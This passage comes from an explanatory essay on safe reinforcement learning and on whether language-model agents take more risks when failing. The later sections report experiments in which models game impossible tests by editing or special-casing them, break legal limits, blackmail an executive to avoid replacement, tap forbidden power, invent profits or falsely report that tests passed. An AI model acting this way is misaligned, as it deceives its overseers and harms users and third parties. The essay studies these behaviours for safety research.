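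No weights single out the best policy, but when both weights are 1, the Lagrangian calculation correctly finds that the agent can spend at most a third of its time at the base. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that this is a peculiarity of constrained MDPs, where the right weights always give the value of the best policy but don't always show how to achieve it.

To fix this, they add the multipliers to the agent's state and train one policy that can respond to any values of λ₁ and λ₂. They keep updating those values after deployment. While the agent neglects a site, that site's multiplier rises, so it in effect tracks how far the agent has fallen short of the time it must spend there. Once the multiplier passes 1 and becomes the higher of the two, the agent goes to that site and stays until the multiplier has fallen again.

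In a test of this method, the agent never divided its time correctly within a single ten-step run, but its average over many runs was exactly a third. In a harder version, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 trials. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent will meet every requirement in the long run and earn close to the highest possible reward.

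This works well for time, because an agent that has neglected a site can make up for it later. It is less suitable for harm, because λ falls after a series of harmless episodes and the agent becomes willing to accept danger again, though it can build up only limited credit because λ can't go below zero. In the four-round task, the agent would attempt some 8-unit episodes and refuse others. That satisfies the average limit but doesn't protect the people affected by the episodes it attempts.

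### When the price changes too late

An ordinary Lagrangian method has to retrain its policy whenever λ changes. In a comparison on the three-place task, the ordinary agent started to stay at the site about 8,000 training runs after λ₁ passed 1, while the agent with multipliers in its state switched immediately.

A delay like this can make training swing back and forth. Suppose each update changes λ by the difference between average harm and the limit, and the four-round agent uses the fast method only when it needs to. With λ at zero, the agent passes every episode and exceeds the limit by 0.05. λ takes 50 updates to reach 2.5, and the agent exceeds the limit throughout. If the policy takes ten more updates to respond, λ reaches 3 before the agent stops attempting 8-unit episodes. Average harm then drops to 0.025, and λ starts to fall. The same delay lets λ fall to 2 before the agent attempts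 those episodes again.

From then on, the agent alternates between causing too much harm for 20 updates and being needlessly cautious for 20. The average over the cycle is exactly 0.075, but a designer who stopped training during a harmful phase would deploy an agent that causes two-thirds more harm than the limit allows.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains these swings with control theory. The usual update is a form of *integral control*, which responds to the total of past errors. A heater that worked this way would keep running after the room was warm enough, because it would still respond to the earlier cold. Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the update, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. These terms damp the swings, and the method set a new record on Safety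 Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards.

Later evidence for this remedy is mixed. Sootla and colleagues found that it made training more stable but left the final policies about as safe as before. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, say that it often does no better than the simple update, citing *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025). *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. It outperformed both earlier kinds of update in simulation but still needs testing on real robots.

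Strict limits make training especially hard. Researchers usually set the cost limit in Safety Gym at 25. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) used a limit of zero, training became so unstable that the Lagrangian methods couldn't earn a reasonable reward.

### Giving the agent a safety budget

Sootla and colleagues enforce a limit in every episode by adding the remaining safety budget to the agent's state. Each episode starts with a budget d, and the agent subtracts every safety cost from it. The agent gets its normal task reward while the budget is at or above zero, and a large penalty at every step once the budget drops below zero. If that penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected penalty would have to stay within budget with probability one. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the guarantee is only approximate.

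This change affects only the environment, so it works with most learning algorithms. On the double pendulum, it gave the best overall performance of the methods tested. In Safety Gym, only a few episodes went over budget, while the standard methods regularly exceeded their limits. In most episodes the agent earned as much task reward as under a Lagrangian method, but in a few it gave up most of the task to stay safe, which lowered the average. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but penalties of 10,000 or more led to new ones, probably because such large numbers made training less accurate.

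The agent has to observe the budget as well as receive the penalty. When Sootla and colleagues hid the budget from the double-pendulum agent, it left much of its safety budget unused and did much worse at its task. It couldn't tell when it had budget to spare, so it was cautious all the time.

The agent also has to experience a range of budgets in training. Kwon and colleagues trained some agents on examples that always started with the largest budget, and others on examples with varied budgets. In a grid world with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, the varied examples covered all 400 combinations of budget and reward that the researchers counted, while the fixed ones covered 179. Agents trained on the varied examples reached the goal more often and incurred lower costs. The results were less consistent in the other four environments, where varied budgets sometimes raised costs.

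The starting budget can also change during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes a method that adjusts it automatically as the agent learns, which can reduce violations before training ends.

These budgets suit quantities that build up gradually, such as time spent near a hazard, but rare accidents are harder to handle. If the four-round agent's budget counted only harms that occurred, a budget of zero would rule out the fast method, and a budget of one would let the agent keep using the fast method until somebody was hurt. The allowance of 0.1 avoids both problems because it counts the risk of harm before anyone gets hurt. But the agent then needs a reliable estimate of that risk, and an agent that underestimates it will exceed the allowance without knowing.

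Another problem is that the constraint doesn't penalize danger until the budget runs out. Suppose the four-round agent has a budget of 0.1 and gets a tiny bonus for finishing early. In a 4-unit episode, it would use its one fast round to collect the bonus, even though it could pass without endangering anyone.

Unused budget is most likely to cause trouble near the end of an episode. An agent that may need its budget later has a reason to save it, just as the forager saved its dangerous visit for the last round. In the final round that reason is gone, so any gain, however small, justifies using the rest of the budget. In the running tasks, Kwon and colleagues deliberately trained their agents on examples of this kind, in which an expert ran at the highest speed whose cost fitted the remaining budget. That makes sense if the budget marks an acceptable level of harm. If every harm is bad, the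 agent also needs a penalty for danger within the budget.

### Setting a limit in every state

A crash can become unavoidable before it happens. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres ahead, the car will crash whatever the driver does.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) defines the *feasible set* as the states from which some policy can obey a safety rule forever. The car is outside this set when the wall is 30 metres away and inside it when the wall is 60 metres away. To find the set, the method learns a *safety value*, which is the worst violation that will occur from a state onwards if the agent follows its current policy. This value is the larger of the violation now and the safety value of the next state. Unlike an average cost,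 it does not fall when the rest of the trip is safe.

Inside the feasible set, the agent maximises reward while keeping the safety value at or below zero. Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had to follow a circle while staying within a band of heights that excluded the circle's top and bottom. Their agent learned to stay within the band and follow the circle closely where it could. A Lagrangian agent and one with a fixed penalty earned more reward but broke the height limits unacceptably often. Another method never broke them, but its drone only flew from side to side. In Safety Gym, Yu and colleagues' method had the fewest violations and earned at least as much reward as the alternatives.

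Yu and colleagues assume that each action has a predictable result. If every action carries some chance of harm, no state is perfectly safe, so the feasible set is empty unless the designer allows a small amount of danger. Their agents also broke the rules more often early in training, because they explored the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it.

Enforcing a safety limit in every state requires a multiplier, λ, for each state. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single λ makes an agent too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough in hazardous ones. They use a *multiplier network*, a neural network that takes the agent's state as input and outputs λ for that state.

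In the four-round task, a designer could cap expected harm at 0.1 from every starting state. The agent needs no penalty in a 4-unit or 5-unit episode, because it can pass without exceeding the cap. In an 8-unit episode, the penalty λ has to be slightly above 2.5 to keep the agent within the cap. The penalty is then highest where the agent is furthest behind, which cancels out its extra incentive to accept danger.

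Multiplier networks are even harder to train than a single λ. An update that is right for one state can also change the penalty for similar states, so the agent may avoid safe ground near a hazard. As the agent learns to avoid the hazard, it collects less data there, so the network may stop assigning a penalty to it.

Zhang and colleagues make two changes to stabilise training. They add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, so that the agent responds before λ has adjusted. They also calculate a target value of λ for each state and train the network to match it. If λ is 2 in some state, predicted cost exceeds the limit by 0.1 and the penalty's strength is 5, the target is 2 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.5.

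On eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, this method had the best overall balance of reward and safety among the algorithms compared. An earlier multiplier network and a single λ both produced large swings in training. The learned values of λ also made physical sense. They rose around each obstacle as a simulated robot sped up and needed more room to brake. These results are good evidence that a state-dependent λ can be learned in simulation. The proof that training converges is less reassuring, because it assumes a simpler relationship between policies and outcomes than most real tasks have.

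A single λ may still be enough in some cases. *EigenSafe* (2025) explains that its multiplier should in theory depend on the state and the action, but a single number grew large enough in training to enforce the safety constraints. A large λ in every state can prevent violations, though it may also make the agent give up reward where there is little danger.

Multiplier networks can work on real robots, although the clearest example concerns learning speed rather than safety. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) used one to set how closely a robot should copy its human operators. The multiplier was high in states where the operators acted consistently and low where they seemed unsure. The robot reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time a leading alternative needed.

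### When no safe action is left

A constrained MDP does not rank policies that all break the limit. A Lagrangian method fills this gap during training, because λ keeps rising until the agent puts almost all its effort into reducing cost. But a single λ responds to the average over many episodes, so one episode in which the agent cannot meet the limit hardly changes it.

Once a safety budget runs out, the agent may have no reason to prevent further harm. In Sootla and colleagues' method, the penalty at each later step doesn't depend on what the agent does. If the agent can't end the episode early, its total penalty is the same whether it causes ten more harms or none. The capped penalty for harm had the same flaw.

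In Yu and colleagues' method, an agent outside the feasible set ignores reward and makes the worst future violation as small as possible. If the designer measures violations by impact speed, the car that can't stop in time will brake as hard as it can. This is much better than having no preference, but because only the worst moment counts, a brief violation is treated the same as a long one with an equally severe peak.

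The hospital's agent can usually stop safely, leaving the old records in place and letting the clinics open late. It loses that option if it starts to overwrite the only copy without enough time to finish. Staying within the feasible set is therefore a reason to refuse the overwrite before it begins, even if overwriting the first file would do no immediate damage.

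## Do language-model agents take more risks when they are failing?

When the four-round agent falls behind, it uses its harmful fast method because that is the best policy under its objective. A language-model agent might do the same because it learned to write by predicting human text, in which desperate people often lie, cheat and steal.

*Desperation-driven risk* is danger or rule-breaking that an agent accepts because it is failing or running out of resources, and would otherwise refuse. Several experiments have produced it in language models, but the effect varies widely between models and tasks. Most of the experiments also can't show whether the behavior comes from an objective or a habit.

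### Objectives and habits

An agent's objective can come from its instructions or from its training. If reinforcement learning rewarded a model for passing tests regardless of how it passed them, the model may have learned to aim to pass by any means. That reward has the same fault as a pass mark that penalizes harm too little.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains how habits could come from text written by people instead. A model first learns to predict a vast amount of it, which requires some grasp of how frightened or desperate people behave. Its developers then train it to play a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people.

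An agent driven by its objective can be expected to break a rule when it can't reach its target otherwise, to stop when an honest outcome is worth more, and to ignore dramatic wording. An agent with human habits may respond to the wording even when the payoffs stay the same, and may break rules for no gain. But people respond to incentives too, so a response to incentives fits both explanations.

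| What researchers change | What a change in behaviour shows |
|---|---|
| The target, or the supply of resources | The agent responds to need, for either reason |
| Wording that leaves the payoffs alone | Learned associations affect the agent |
| A pattern of activity inside the model | That pattern affects behaviour, whatever its origin |

The last row needs careful interpretation. Activating the AgRP neurons of a fed mouse makes it accept more danger without changing its energy reserves, but natural selection presumably linked hunger to boldness because the link helped animals survive and reproduce. A model could likewise pursue an objective it learned in training through an internal signal of desperation.

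### Tasks that only cheating can complete

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. They took ordinary tasks and made the tests, the short programs that check whether code works, contradict the written specification. To do this, they either changed one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, or added a test that contradicted an existing one.

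The models had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass was therefore *reward hacking*, scoring well on a task's measure without achieving the task's purpose. Some models edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

The results for GPT-5 show how much the details matter:

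| Task | Conditions | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large project, one altered answer | Strict instructions | 76% |
| Large project, contradictory tests | Looser instructions | 66% |
| Large project, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 54% |
| Large project, contradictory tests | Option to ask for human help | 9% |
| Short problem, contradictory tests | Loosest instructions | 92% |
| Short problem, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 1% |

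These rates show how often models cheat when honest success is impossible, but not how much repeated failure adds to the cheating. The best evidence on that comes from giving models up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure. Averaged over all the models, this raised cheating on the contradictory large-project tasks from 33% to 38%. Even that small increase may not be an effect of repeated failure, because more attempts also give a model more chances to find a cheat that works.

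The option to ask for help had a much larger effect on GPT-5, which could be explained by an agent maximizing an objective. Suppose passing is worth 1 to the agent, breaking the rules subtracts 0.6, and an honest failure is worth nothing. Cheating is then worth 0.4, so the agent should cheat rather than fail honestly. But if it can report the fault, and doing so is worth 0.5, it should report it because that is worth more than cheating. The forager that survived 70% of hungry nights stayed at the safe site for the same reason. However, asking for help also ended the run at once, which removed later chances to cheat, and the option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

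Newer models have superseded the eight that Zhong and colleagues tested, including GPT-5. More recent results cover single tasks from the benchmark, so we can't compare them directly with averages over a whole benchmark. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report that the open model Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs on one task and 41% on another, and that Gemma-4-31B cheated in 42% of runs.

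### Targets beyond the reach of honest work

Business targets can have the same effect as impossible tests. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 cases involving tasks such as managing investments, setting wages and advising customers. Violations included exceeding a legal limit, hiding a fee and misusing private data. The models broke the rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded, did so in 10.7%.

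Ling and colleagues also followed agents over 30 periods. One group had a fixed performance target. For the other, the target rose every ten periods until no permitted action could reach it. Averaged over the eight models, the violation rates were:

| | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, rising target | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Wages, rising target | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |
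| Either task, fixed target | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same agent can follow one rule under pressure and break another. In the last ten periods of the wage task, the target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five models paid an illegal wage. GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-5 never did, but GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the investment limit in at least 90% of decisions once they couldn't reach that target legally.

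Only the target differed between the groups, so the rising target must have caused the violations. This is the clearest evidence that agents break rules because they are falling short of a target. The sudden jump in violations resembles a forager's switch to a dangerous site when a safe one can no longer provide enough food. But the target also rose in jumps, so the experiment can't show whether agents would respond as abruptly to a gradual rise.

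In separate tests of single decisions, no model exceeded the investment limit when a user asked it to, but two models exceeded the limit in over 90% of cases when given only a target for returns. This is a response to need, but the tests can't show what causes it. Either an objective that leaves out the rule or imitation of an employee who refuses an improper order and then cuts corners to meet a quota would produce the same result.

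### A signal of desperation

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the full paper behind Anthropic's summary, looked for signals of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built each signal in four steps:

1. The model wrote short stories about characters who felt a particular emotion, 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model, recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers, and averaged the lists for each emotion.
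3. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
4. They removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

The result is a *vector*, a list of numbers that describes one pattern of activity. The "desperate" vector became active when a user described long unemployment and an eviction notice without naming any emotion. In another test, the researchers changed only the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking, and the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels.

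Anthropic reports that the "desperate" vector also became active when Claude was deep into a coding session and noticed it was using up its token budget. In another task, Claude had to write a function that could sum a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The vector's activity was low during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It peaked when Claude considered a shortcut that worked only for the numbers in the tests, and fell once the shortcut passed.

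To test whether the pattern affects behaviour, the researchers used *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity. Adding the "desperate" pattern increased cheating on a set of impossible coding tasks, and adding the "calm" pattern reduced it.

Similar effects appeared in a staged test of blackmail. The model played an email assistant at a fictional company and received information that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The "desperate" vector raised this rate and the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely blackmails anyone in these tests.

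Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, as expected if something like fear had been holding the model back. Moderate anger increased blackmail too, but under strong anger the model revealed the affair to the whole company. This gave up its leverage, so it could hardly have helped the model avoid replacement. The disclosure looks more like an imitation of an angry person, although strong steering might disrupt any plan.

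The model's text did not reliably show its internal state. When "calm" was reduced, the model cheated and its text included capital letters and celebratory exclamations. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical.

Steering leaves the task and its payoffs unchanged, so the stated objective can't account for these effects by itself. Anthropic also reports that the vectors originate in the first stage of training, on human text, and that later training changes when they become active. This is evidence that the pattern comes from human text, though rewards in later training could still have linked it to cheating.

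Critics dispute what the vectors represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested a much cruder method, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers and averages the lists. This method matched stories to the right one of 12 emotions 41% to 51% of the time, against about 8% for guessing. Detecting emotion in stories is therefore weak evidence that a model has a concept of it. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the vectors may represent situations that tend to go with an emotion, so a "desperate" vector might stand for having few options left. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that human emotions reorganise thought, for example by narrowing attention, and that Claude's representations do not.

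The first objection doesn't apply to the steering results, because steering a pattern that merely accompanied cheating would not change how often the agent cheated. The other two matter more for naming the cause of rule-breaking than for predicting it. If a representation of having few options left makes an agent cheat, the danger is the same whether or not we call that representation an emotion.

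### A rise before cheating, but no fixed trigger

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues studied failure more directly. They had three open models write short accounts of 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano, repairing a leak and merging computer code. The work went well in some accounts and badly in others, but none mentioned cheating, and the instructions banned emotional language. The difference between the models' average activity on the two kinds of account gave a vector for *task badness*.

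The vector responded to failure rather than to large numbers. When the researchers told a model that its fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test had taken M seconds, task badness rose with N, up to about ten failures, but did not rise in the same way with M.

They then steered Qwen3.6-27B against task badness on the task where it cheated most. The strengths below are fractions of the overall size of the model's internal activity:

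| Strength of steering against task badness | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.125 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 39% |
| 0.375 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

Steering against desperation at a strength of 0.25 reduced cheating only to 64%. A random pattern had no effect, but steering against nostalgia, an unrelated emotion, reduced cheating to 83%. On the task where Qwen normally cheated in 41% of runs, adding task badness raised the rate to 87%.

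With moderate steering, the model still recognised that the tests contradicted each other but tried honest fixes for longer. With the strongest steering, it stopped cheating partly because it no longer recognised that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed, so nobody could rely on its reports.

The researchers also split the vector into a part that overlapped with the patterns for 53 emotions and a remainder more related to the state of the task. Steering against the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, while steering against the remainder at the same strength reduced it to 70%. Mood therefore seems to matter more than the state of the task. This doesn't settle the dispute over Anthropic's vectors, because the emotion patterns used to make the split may themselves represent situations.

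Without steering, task badness in Qwen rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the model's activity over the ten turns before it cheated, but hardly changed over the same stretch in runs without cheating. After the model altered the tests, task badness fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, compared with 5.6% at the end of runs that kept failing without cheating.

The evidence suggests that no fixed level of task badness triggers cheating. In 73% of the honest runs, task badness reached the level at which other runs turned to cheating. Suppose it stays near 6% throughout an honest run and climbs from 2% to 5% in a run that cheats. A trigger at 5.5% would predict cheating only in the honest run. The rise in task badness within a run is a better predictor, though still far from decisive. In a randomly chosen pair of one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run has the larger rise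 about 77% of the time.

The foraging models don't predict a fixed trigger either, because a forager's best choice depends on the time remaining as well as its reserves. A task can still have a sharp threshold even if no fixed level of the internal signal triggers cheating. For example, a coding task may give credit only if every test passes.

The results for the other models are weaker:

- **Gemma-4-31B**: Task badness rose before cheating on an impossible coding task, and steering against it reduced cheating from 42% to 20%. Steering made no significant difference on a business task in which the agent could copy a competitor's work. The instructions there did not clearly forbid copying.
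- **GPT-OSS-20B**: Task badness was high in all failing runs, whether or not the model cheated. Steering against it reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two random patterns reduced it even further, to 1 run in 146, apparently by making the model reason for longer.

The pattern can change Qwen's behaviour, but the effective doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise before cheating, so the natural rise probably accounts for only part of the cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that this kind of pressure may help explain the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. However, the evaluation group METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored.

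### Agents that run out of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a position much like a foraging animal's. The agents were on a grid where every action used energy, and they died if they ran out. The instructions described these rules but did not tell the agents to stay alive.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Either could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, two Gemini models in 50%, and the other five models in none. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests each model had only six trials, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five.

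The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's stayed at 50%. The sentence didn't change what an agent would gain by attacking, so a drop as large as GPT-4o's points to learned associations more than to a stable objective. With only six trials in each condition, though, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The test also had no matching version with plentiful food, so it can't show how much scarcity contributed to the attacks.

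In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north. All but one model always complied when the path was safe. When the only path crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, four models complied in 33% of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still always complied. The agents that refused gave up the task to avoid danger to themselves, which is the opposite of what the desperate forager does. An agent can therefore have something like a drive to survive without becoming reckless in pursuing its task.

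In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of the same model had to survive 13 turns, each using one unit of power a turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid, which gave ten units but took power from hospitals and homes. The instructions called tapping the grid a major ethical violation. The study covered 11 models and 570 runs, with low, medium or high supplies of power.

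Scarcity significantly changed how often five of the models used the grid. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, used it 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. But agents in the plentiful condition started with enough power to survive, so they didn't need the grid at all. They took more than they could use, much as the models in *BioBlue* kept consuming past their targets. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever used the grid, even when power was scarce.

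The researchers also told agents how they felt. Agents received messages about guilt and an impulse to put things right after violations, and messages about satisfaction after sharing power or joining other agents. When power was scarce, the two kinds of message together reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid from 69% of turns to 15%. The messages did not change how much power the agents needed, so the result is consistent with the model responding to descriptions of emotion. But an impulse to put things right is close to an instruction, and an agent might obey it without any tendency to act on guilt.

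Scarcity had less effect in *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026). Five small open models lost energy with every token they generated and gained it by answering questions. The researchers instructed them to survive and to maximise either their own energy or the group's. When the researchers halved the number of available jobs, some agents showed slight signs of caution, spending less energy and resting more often. When the researchers added a way to sabotage jobs that used little energy, the agents used it only four times across all the runs.

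This simulation also offers some evidence about variance. A hard job yielded 800 units of energy if the agent succeeded and nothing if it failed, while an easy one yielded 200. Under the energy budget rule, agents should choose hard jobs more often when energy is scarce. With scarcity, the share of hard jobs fell from 38% to 33% among agents working for themselves and rose from 36% to 39% among those working for the group. Removing the agents' memory of earlier rounds had a much larger effect, raising the share to 57% and 58%. Remembering past results seems to have made these agents less willing to gamble, probably because they had seen how often hard jobs failed.

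Newer models have replaced those in the two 2025 studies, so the studies' exact rates are little help in predicting what current agents would do. The differences between models are more useful. Under the same rules, some attacked or tapped the grid repeatedly while others never did, which makes a universal survival instinct unlikely.

### Are the agents playing a part?

A scenario about a dying agent or an executive's affair reads like fiction, and a model trained on fiction may just continue the story. Masumori and Ikegami mentioned killing and dying in their prompts, then asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". If agents act desperately only in such scenarios, that behaviour is a poor guide to how they act in ordinary work.

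Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, provide some of the best evidence for this objection, although they interpret their results differently. They gave 20 models 1,000 scenarios, each with a safe choice that might get the agent shut down and a risky one that would keep it running. The models had to give a "superficial thought" for users to see and a hidden "inner thought" that guided their real actions. GPT-5-Chat made the risky choice in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones.

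Lu and colleagues conclude that models often conceal risky intentions. But a request for a public thought and a secret one suggests that the two should differ. The researchers also asked three small models for a single answer, and the risky choice became much rarer:

| Model | Risky "inner thought" | Risky single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.9% | 4.1% |
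| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 6.3% |

Much of the apparent misconduct in these models therefore depends on asking them for a hidden thought. Still, Qwen3-8B's rate of risky single answers rose from 8.2% to 46.4% when the researchers told it that its mission mattered most and that shutdown would make it useless.

Their test of a financial agent is stronger evidence, because the agent acted on files instead of reporting its thoughts. It had to report a company's results for five years, under threat of dismissal for repeated losses. In the two profitable years, all four models reported accurately in every run. By the third year of losses, three of them invented profits in 80% of runs and the fourth did so in 40%. Some also altered the original data to match. Each model had only five runs. The profitable years also had no losses to hide, so comparing them with the loss years can't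 show how much the threat of dismissal contributed.

An agent that is role-playing can still do harm, for example by destroying the hospital's patient records while acting like a desperate clerk. Anthropic also describes the assistant itself as a character that the model plays, and if so, ordinary work is a kind of role-play too. The possibility of role-play is a better reason to doubt the rates from dramatic scenarios than to ignore the behaviour.

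The coding and business tests are much less dramatic, but rule-breaking in them may come from misunderstanding rather than desperation. In one of Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' examples, Qwen decided that the contradictory test contained a typo and edited it. This broke an explicit instruction, but Qwen may have been trying to correct a mistake. An agent that misunderstands its permissions needs clearer instructions, which may not stop a desperate agent from breaking rules it already understands.

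An experiment with the hospital's agent could distinguish risks taken to meet an objective from risks taken out of habit. Researchers could give every agent the same half-finished transfer at seven in the morning, tell some that the clinics can open late and others that they can't, and write the error messages in either a neutral or an anguished tone. If the agents overwrite the records more often when the clinics can't open late, they are responding to need. If the tone changes their behaviour when the consequences of lateness are the same, the likely cause is a habit learned from human text.

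## How should the trade-off depend on the agent's state?

An animal with poor prospects can reasonably accept more danger, because the value of the future it risks losing, V(x), is small. For the hospital's agent, V(x) is the wrong measure of the loss, because the patients bear that loss. Missing chemotherapy harms a patient no less when the transfer had been going badly.

Suppose a designer copied the animal's rule and multiplied the penalty for each harm by the agent's chance of passing. If the full penalty is 4, an agent with a 90% chance of passing would apply a penalty of 3.6, and an agent with a 10% chance would apply 0.4. The agent that will probably fail would accept nine times as much danger to other people for the same gain.

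A designer can also copy the rule by accident, by ending a run without reward as soon as the agent harms someone. The agent then loses V(x), whatever it could still have earned, which is exactly what an animal loses by dying. The four-round agent would therefore behave like the four-round forager. If it needed 8 units, it would use the fast method in every round, and if it needed 9, it would lose nothing by harming people.

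Poor prospects justify accepting more danger when the same person bears the danger and gets the benefit. A surgeon may offer a dying patient an operation that would be too risky for a healthier one. That decision should depend on the patient's prospects, not on the surgeon's career prospects.

An agent that always gives the same weight to a given harm can still behave differently as its state changes, because the benefit of acting can change. People often forgive a starving man for stealing bread because he needs it so badly, even though the baker loses as much as he would to any other thief. An agent that is about to fail a test has no comparable need. The benefit that counts is how much the finished task helps people, and a designer's score can badly overstate that.

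### When the agent's state should matter

A rescue robot in a collapsed building has found a trapped man who needs the oxygen it carries. It can reach him in 30 minutes through a cleared corridor. It can also cross a cracked floor in 10 minutes, with a 5% chance of bringing the ceiling down and killing him. Without oxygen, he has a 40% chance of surviving.

A low battery justifies more danger only when it leaves the man without a safer way to get help. With an hour of battery left, the robot should take the corridor. With 20 minutes left, it can reach him only by crossing the floor. If no other help is coming, it should cross, because that raises his chance of surviving from 40% to 95%. If a second robot can safely bring oxygen in time, the first should report his position and wait, even though its battery is just as low.

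The animal's rule does work well for risks to the robot itself. A robot that will lose power in five minutes, somewhere nobody can retrieve it, has little future use left to protect. It can enter a passage that will probably crush it to send back one last picture, provided nobody else is at risk. A designer therefore needs two penalties, one for damage to the robot that falls as its remaining usefulness falls, and one for harm to people that doesn't. A single "risk tolerance" setting that rises as the battery drains would also make the robot more willing to endanger people.

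Low battery can also make the same act more dangerous to others. If the robot stalls halfway along the only corridor, it blocks the rescuers behind it. This resembles state-dependent safety in animals, and it means the robot should be more cautious when its battery is low.

Here is how some features of an agent's state should affect the danger to others that it accepts:

| Feature of the agent's state | Effect on acceptable danger to others |
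|---|---|
| Few safe options left | More, if people will otherwise suffer a greater harm |
| Little energy or time left | Depends on what the agent can still do for people |
| Poor physical condition | Less, if it makes the action more dangerous |
| Harm already done | No discount on further harm |
| Repeated failure or a low score | No increase |
| Threat of replacement or shutdown | No increase |

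Repeated failure may even be a reason for an agent to accept less danger. If it has been wrong ten times about whether its repair would work, it should put less trust in its estimate of how safe the next repair is.

The first row creates a problem because an agent can use up its own safe options. Suppose the four-round agent needs 4 units, each round of work uses computing time worth 0.1, and the designer waives the penalty for harm once the agent can no longer pass safely. Working safely for four rounds is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the agent instead idles for two rounds, it can pass only by using the fast method twice, so the waiver applies and the plan is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The agent therefore gains by creating an emergency. With the full penalty of 4 per harm, the same plan would be worth 0.

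Keeping the penalty for danger during emergencies removes this incentive. The rescue robot doesn't need an exemption, because the man's better chance of survival already outweighs the danger of the floor.

### Paying for an honest stop

One remedy is to make failure less costly to the agent. Let the designer pay the four-round agent 0.7 for stopping honestly, which means reporting that it can't finish within the rules. With w = 4, each fast round still costs 0.4 on average, but passing is now worth only 0.3 more than stopping. No fast round can be worth that price, so the agent refuses all danger. It still completes 4-unit tasks, because it can do so safely and earn 1. (Any credit above 0.6 would have the same effect.)

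Partial credit narrows the gap between success and failure, while a penalty for failing widens it. The option to ask for help in *ImpossibleBench* may have worked like partial credit, but it reduced cheating much less in one model than in another, so designers can't assume that every model will ask for help instead of cheating.

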